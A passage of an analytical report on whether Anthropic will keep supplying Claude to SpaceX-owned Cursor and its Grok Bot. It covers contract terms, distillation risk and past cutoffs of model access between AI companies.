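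OpenAI described how it handles such customers in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on August 28. It says it typically relies on custom contracts with "a large partner like SpaceX". Its custom contract with Cursor gave it a limited period to cancel if Cursor changed owners. The longest notice the contract allowed was 76 days, from August 28 to November 12. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI and SpaceX made a new deal in December for Cursor, which SpaceX now calls Grok Build.

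Cursor very probably has a custom contract with Anthropic too. It uses far more of Anthropic's models than an ordinary API customer, and it refers to its own agreements when it promises that suppliers generally don't keep prompts or answers. Such a contract could define which products may use Claude, set out the ban on training in more detail, or give Anthropic the right to inspect records. It could also contain a clause on changes of ownership like OpenAI's. Anthropic's standard terms have no such clause. They forbid a customer to transfer the contract without Anthropic's consent, but a company that is bought normally remains the party to its own contracts.

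It is less clear that a contract with Cursor would cover Grok Bot. Cursor includes the app in its subscriptions and chooses the models it runs on, so Cursor could call Grok Bot one of its own products. But SpaceXAI also sells the app under its own name, through SuperGrok and X. If the contract covers only Cursor's products, Cursor would be passing Claude on to another part of SpaceX, which might need separate approval.

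The lack of a public contract is weak evidence that none exists. SpaceX didn't file even its much larger computing agreements with Anthropic. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Collins, 2026) reports that SpaceX justified this in June by pointing to the 90-day exit. A contract for Claude worth perhaps a twentieth as much could easily stay private. Anthropic has also had two months since Musk's post to object, and SpaceXAI's documentation still named Opus 5.5 in mid-November. Anthropic most likely knows about the arrangement and accepts it, either in a contract or by not objecting.

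### Tom Brown's statement

The closest thing to a public comment from Anthropic was a post by Tom Brown, one of its cofounders, on the evening OpenAI announced its decision on Cursor. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026) quotes Brown calling Cursor "a trusted partner of Anthropic since Sonnet 3.5", a Claude model from 2024. Brown said Anthropic would "continue to increase compute to support Claude models in Cursor", and was "excited for what comes next with them at SpaceX".

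Brown wrote this two weeks after SpaceX completed the purchase, so Anthropic knew who owned Cursor. The post shows that Anthropic didn't see a competitor's ownership as a reason to stop supplying Claude. If its contract with Cursor let it cancel after a change of owner, it evidently didn't plan to. Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep supplying Cursor, since Cursor buys a lot of Claude and SpaceX was already renting Anthropic a data centre.

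Brown didn't mention Grok Bot in the post, although the app had been on sale for 17 days and customers' records show it using Claude only a few days later. "What comes next" might include Grok Bot, but it could equally refer to new versions of Cursor, and Brown may have chosen vague words to be friendly to a customer on a bad day. Providing more computing power for programmers who pick Claude from a menu is also different from permitting a competitor to run its office app on Claude. Brown didn't mention training either.

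The post has very little legal force. It isn't a signed amendment, and a message on a social network probably isn't valid notice under the terms, which require notice to be delivered to the other party. SpaceXAI could cite the post as a sign of goodwill, but it would be unwise to rely on it when building a product.

### The risk of distillation

Anthropic has more to fear from a competitor training a model on Claude's outputs than from Grok Bot running on Claude. In *distillation*, a company trains its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The weaker model learns to imitate the stronger one, which saves the company much of the work of finding out how to do the task well.

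Grok Bot could supply unusually good data for training a Grok model to imitate Claude. If SpaceXAI stores what the harness sends Claude at each step, along with the action Claude chooses, it could train the Grok model to choose the same action when given the same input. It could improve the data by keeping only jobs that customers accepted without corrections. The records wouldn't necessarily include all of Claude's reasoning, but they would show what Claude did and whether it worked.

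On the assumptions used earlier to estimate SpaceXAI's bill, Claude would write about 200 billion tokens a week. Anyone who bought that much work from Anthropic only to train a model would also have to invent four million realistic office tasks. Grok Bot's customers supply those tasks, and their subscriptions help pay for Claude's answers.

SpaceXAI has an obvious motive to train a Grok model to imitate Claude, since one that did so well on Bots' jobs would save it money on every job. Cursor, which is part of the same group of companies, runs the servers that handle the Bots' requests and trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI.

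There is no public evidence that either has trained a Grok model on Claude's answers. Grok 4.7 is unlikely to have been distilled from Grok Bot, because the app had been on sale for only six weeks when the model came out. There would be much more time to do this for a later Grok model. Anthropic also has some reason to worry, given the record of Musk's companies. OpenAI says that Musk admitted under oath this year that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, which OpenAI describes as similar to xAI's own, and it links to a news report about distillation. OpenAI is an opponent of Musk's and chose its words accordingly, but its account rests on sworn testimony.

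Anthropic would have trouble detecting distillation through Grok Bot. A company that distils another company's model usually has to send it masses of questions written for the purpose, and the supplier can look for such patterns. Grok Bot's requests would be for real work, such as invoices and sales emails, and the copying would take place afterwards on computers that Anthropic can't see.

The first safeguard on record is the ban in Anthropic's terms, which Anthropic can enforce by suspending a customer it reasonably suspects of breaking it. The second is Cursor's Privacy Mode, which rules out training on a customer's Grok Bot data, including by SpaceXAI. But Cursor designed that setting to protect its own customers, and Anthropic doesn't control it. A customer who turns it off may be allowing training on Claude's answers as well as their own files.

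Neither company has said how long Cursor keeps Claude's answers, or whether the people who train Grok models have access to them. SpaceXAI could learn a lot from Grok Bot without breaking the ban, for example by giving a Grok model the same jobs and rewarding it when it finishes them correctly. To do that safely, it would first have to remove Claude's steps from the records, and it hasn't said whether it does.

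It is also unknown whether Anthropic can check compliance with the ban on training. Under the standard terms, customers must answer reasonable requests for information that support compliance with the Usage Policy, Anthropic's separate rules on acceptable uses of Claude. The terms don't clearly extend this duty to the ban on training, and they give Anthropic no general right to inspect a customer's records, though a custom contract might do either. Anthropic may not train its own models on what customers send or receive, so only SpaceXAI could use the Bots' work to improve a model.

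If Anthropic proved distillation, the standard terms would limit its compensation. They exclude lost profits and cap either side's damages at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, although courts may not enforce such a cap after deliberate wrongdoing. Anthropic could also ask a court to order the customer to stop. But the terms don't expressly require a customer to delete a model it has already trained on Claude's answers, and that model would keep working after Anthropic cut off the customer's access to Claude.

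## When AI companies have cut off a rival's access

SpaceXAI can't take its supply of Claude for granted. Three times between June 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic stopped supplying a competitor, or a company that a competitor was reportedly about to buy, apparently with less than a week's notice each time. In August 2026, OpenAI gave Cursor about eleven weeks' notice that it would cut off access, then made a new deal with SpaceX in December. In every case, the supplier later allowed or offered some access again.

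### OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor

On August 28, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed November 12 as the last day. Until then, Cursor could keep the OpenAI models it already had but would get no new ones, including the upcoming Astra. Cursor could also choose to end the supply sooner, according to a help page OpenAI published for Cursor's users.

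November 12 was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed on August 14, which suggests that the change-of-ownership clause gave OpenAI 90 days from the sale to end the supply.

OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner, SpaceX. It didn't accuse Cursor of doing anything wrong, and it praised Cursor's team, which it had worked with for nearly four years. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It cited Musk's admission under oath about xAI and said Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company.

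The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* says Musk testified in court that xAI had "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and that he called this standard industry practice. OpenAI described the admission more broadly. It also said it felt more responsible for how customers used its models as the models became more capable.

OpenAI also had an unstated commercial motive, since Cursor competes with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision strengthened Codex and made access to models a competitive weapon. OpenAI may have both distrusted Musk and welcomed the chance to weaken a competitor.

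Cursor replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of its user traffic. Musk responded that he could not care less, according to The State of AI. Cursor had an interest in making the loss sound small, and its figure measured traffic rather than revenue. But Cursor had alternatives. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that it was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceXAI in July, and tbreak added that it would keep its models from Anthropic and Google.

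OpenAI reversed its decision with the December deal, just over three months after saying publicly that it couldn't trust SpaceX. It is unclear whether Cursor's users lost access to OpenAI's models for a time after November 12.

When Musk promised the "best back end model" in his announcement about Claude, he was in practice choosing among suppliers that were willing to stay. On October 7, OpenAI's models were due to disappear from Cursor in five weeks, and OpenAI was refusing to supply newer ones, so building Grok Bot around them would have been a large risk for SpaceXAI. Musk may well have chosen Opus 5.5 anyway, since it led the Artificial Analysis index at the time, but it had less competition than his wording implied.

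### Anthropic's three cutoffs

In early June 2025, Anthropic cut nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding tool similar to Cursor. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given it "less than five days of notice", according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion.

Anthropic's cofounder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main reason for cutting Windsurf's access was OpenAI's reported purchase of the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* quotes him as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, and The American Bazaar reported that a spokesperson had told TechCrunch that Anthropic was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships".

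Windsurf stopped offering Claude directly to its free users, let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts, and promoted Google's Gemini as a replacement. Its paying users regained direct access some weeks later, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf, which removed Anthropic's main objection.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on July 29, 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. Wired reported it three days later. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude Code before the release of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI replied that its actions were "industry standard", according to The American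 Bazaar. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

That exception matters to SpaceXAI, which has to compare Claude with Grok if it wants to pick the better model for each task. Anthropic was apparently willing to let a competitor measure Claude, but it objected to the competitor's engineers using Claude to help build their own products.

xAI's staff lost Claude in January 2026. The journalist Kylie Robison broke the story, as Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* noted. In a memo she obtained, Tony Wu told colleagues that many of them had probably already noticed Anthropic's models failing to respond in Cursor. Wu passed on Cursor's explanation that this was "a new policy Anthropic is enforcing for all its major competitors". VentureBeat's sources instead described Anthropic as enforcing its commercial terms. The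 two accounts differ, since a policy against competitors would apply to xAI however it used Claude, whereas a breach depends on what its engineers did.

There may well have been a breach. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that xAI had spent months training its coding models directly on Claude's answers. After the cutoff, its engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary service, Blackbox AI. The report concerns models that xAI trained before Grok Bot existed, so it isn't evidence that SpaceXAI has used the Bots' work in this way. But if the report is right, the part of SpaceX that now runs Claude inside Grok Bot has distilled Claude before, and continued after Anthropic tried to stop it.

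| Supplier and customer | Reason given | Notice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025 | OpenAI's reported purchase, and a shortage of computing power | Less than five days | Paying users regained access within weeks |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, July 2025 | Breach of terms | Apparently none | Anthropic offered access for benchmarking and safety tests |
| Anthropic and xAI staff, January 2026 | A policy on major competitors, according to Wu | Apparently none | Claude was running in Grok Bot by September |
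| OpenAI and Cursor, August 2026 | Distrust of SpaceX after earlier breaches | 76 days | The companies made a new deal in December |

The Windsurf and OpenAI cases are well documented because both sides commented publicly. The xAI case rests on a leaked memo and unnamed sources.

### Breach, ownership and competition

A company can cut off a customer because the customer broke its rules, was bought by another company, or competes with it. These reasons often overlap, but they carry different risks for SpaceXAI.

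SpaceXAI has the most control over the risk of a breach, since it can decide not to train Grok on Claude's answers, but it has less control over whether Anthropic suspects it of doing so. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend access on reasonable suspicion, and xAI's reported conduct would make that suspicion easier to justify. OpenAI explained its decision to leave Cursor by citing what other Musk companies had done under other contracts, rather than a new breach.

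SpaceX's ownership of Cursor is probably now the least likely reason for Anthropic to cut off access, since Tom Brown posted in support of Cursor after SpaceX had bought it. If Anthropic's contract gave it 90 days to cancel, as OpenAI's seems to have done, that right would also have expired on November 12. Anthropic doesn't always need such a clause, though, since it cut Windsurf's access because of reports of a sale that never took place.

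SpaceXAI can't do much about competing with Anthropic unless it stops developing Grok. Kaplan's remark about OpenAI would apply equally to SpaceX, which trains its own models and sells an agent that overlaps with Anthropic's products. Anthropic supplies it anyway, so Anthropic doesn't treat competition as a sufficient reason to refuse a customer, whatever Cursor told xAI in January. Anthropic can overlook competition when it has other reasons to sell, and it could presumably object again later.

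### What changed between January and October

In January, xAI's engineers were using Claude to write their own software. In October, Grok Bot was using it for customers' office work, and SpaceXAI was presumably paying Anthropic for every token. Selling Claude for tasks like handling customers' invoices helps a competitor's business, but it doesn't directly help the competitor build a better model.

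This difference can't explain everything, because Akshaya said SpaceXAI's staff had also been using Opus 5.5 for some time. Anthropic had released the model only two weeks before Musk's announcement, so either "some time" was short or SpaceXAI had early access. Either way, Anthropic had apparently lifted or relaxed the January restriction for at least some staff.

SpaceX also now owned Cursor. In January Anthropic could shut out xAI and still keep Cursor as a customer, but after August, refusing to deal with SpaceX would have meant losing Cursor too. Anthropic could have supplied Cursor's programmers and barred Grok Bot, but there is no sign that it tried.

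By October, Anthropic also depended on SpaceX for computing power. It had no such agreement in January, but had now been renting Colossus 1 for five months. Kaplan had given a shortage of computing power as one reason for dropping Windsurf, and SpaceX was relieving that shortage.

OpenAI's withdrawal also gave Anthropic a chance to win over some of the programmers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor, and to look like the more dependable supplier. Brown posted only hours after OpenAI's announcement, when those programmers needed a replacement. The State of AI commented that the company that invented this kind of cutoff had declined to use it.

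Brown's description of Cursor as a trusted partner is the only reason anyone at Anthropic has given, but it can't be the full explanation. Windsurf was also a coding tool used by many programmers who liked Claude, and Anthropic dropped it as soon as a competitor seemed likely to buy it. Cursor was a larger customer than Windsurf, and its new owner was also Anthropic's landlord. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered more.

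Anthropic may also have concluded that cutoffs don't hold a competitor back for long. Wu told xAI's staff in January that losing Claude would push them to develop their own coding models, and six months later SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5. A company that can buy Claude has less need to build a substitute. This would be a sensible reason to keep supplying SpaceXAI, but there's no evidence that Anthropic thinks this way.

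The next year may help show which of these explanations is right. If Anthropic tolerated Grok Bot mainly because it needed the chips, SpaceXAI's position would weaken once Anthropic had replaced them. If Anthropic mainly wanted Cursor's business, replacing the chips would change little.

### What routing can replace

Routing makes a cutoff much less disruptive for customers. When Windsurf lost Claude, its free users had to connect their own accounts or switch to another model. If Grok Bot lost Claude, Cursor could send the next request to Grok 4.7 or to a model from Google or OpenAI without any action from the customer, and the Bot would keep its files, logins and memory.

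With good routing, losing a model lowers performance on each task by the gap between that model and the best one still available. If Grok 4.7 replaced Claude, the drop would probably be small for office documents and larger for long technical jobs. A cheaper Claude model couldn't be the replacement, since Anthropic would presumably withdraw them all.

The number of jobs affected depends on how much of the work the lost model was doing. Suppose its replacement fails at one in ten of the jobs it would have done correctly. If the lost model handled 5 percent of the work, as Cursor said of OpenAI's, the switch would spoil one job in 200. If it ran every Bot, as Lauren said of Opus 5.5, the switch would spoil one in ten. Cursor could dismiss OpenAI's departure because it relied so little on OpenAI, but if Lauren was right, SpaceXAI relied too heavily on Claude to dismiss losing it for the same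 reason.

Changing the model also takes more than redirecting requests. Developers adjust a harness's instructions to suit a particular model, and another may follow them less well. A customer may have saved a routine that Claude carries out correctly but another model misinterprets. Grok 4.7 should have less trouble than most models because it was trained on this harness.

The replacement needs enough chips too. If the Bots do about four million jobs a week, as estimated earlier, an outside supplier might not be able to handle that much work right away. SpaceXAI could run Grok on its own chips, though it might have to take some away from training new models.

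Outside suppliers could also cut off SpaceXAI's access. Google and OpenAI both compete with SpaceXAI, and OpenAI has threatened to withdraw once. SpaceXAI can avoid this risk only by using a Grok model.

The length of notice would make a large difference to SpaceXAI. In the 76 days that OpenAI gave Cursor, it could run a replacement on thousands of real jobs, find out where it failed and adjust the harness. In five days it could do little more than switch over and rely on complaints to find the failures. SpaceXAI could prepare by always sending a small share of jobs to Grok, to learn in advance which ones would suffer. Grok Bot would have provided that experience in September, when it was using both Claude and Grok, but if every Bot has run on Opus 5.5 since October, SpaceXAI may have less recent evidence of how well Grok would cope.

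When OpenAI planned to leave Cursor, programmers could connect their own OpenAI accounts for work in the desktop app. But OpenAI warned that this wouldn't work for Cursor's automatic choice of models, its cloud agents or its automations, which are the features most like Grok Bot. Customers who already pay Anthropic for Claude can't connect their accounts to a Bot either, because Grok Bot doesn't let them choose the model.
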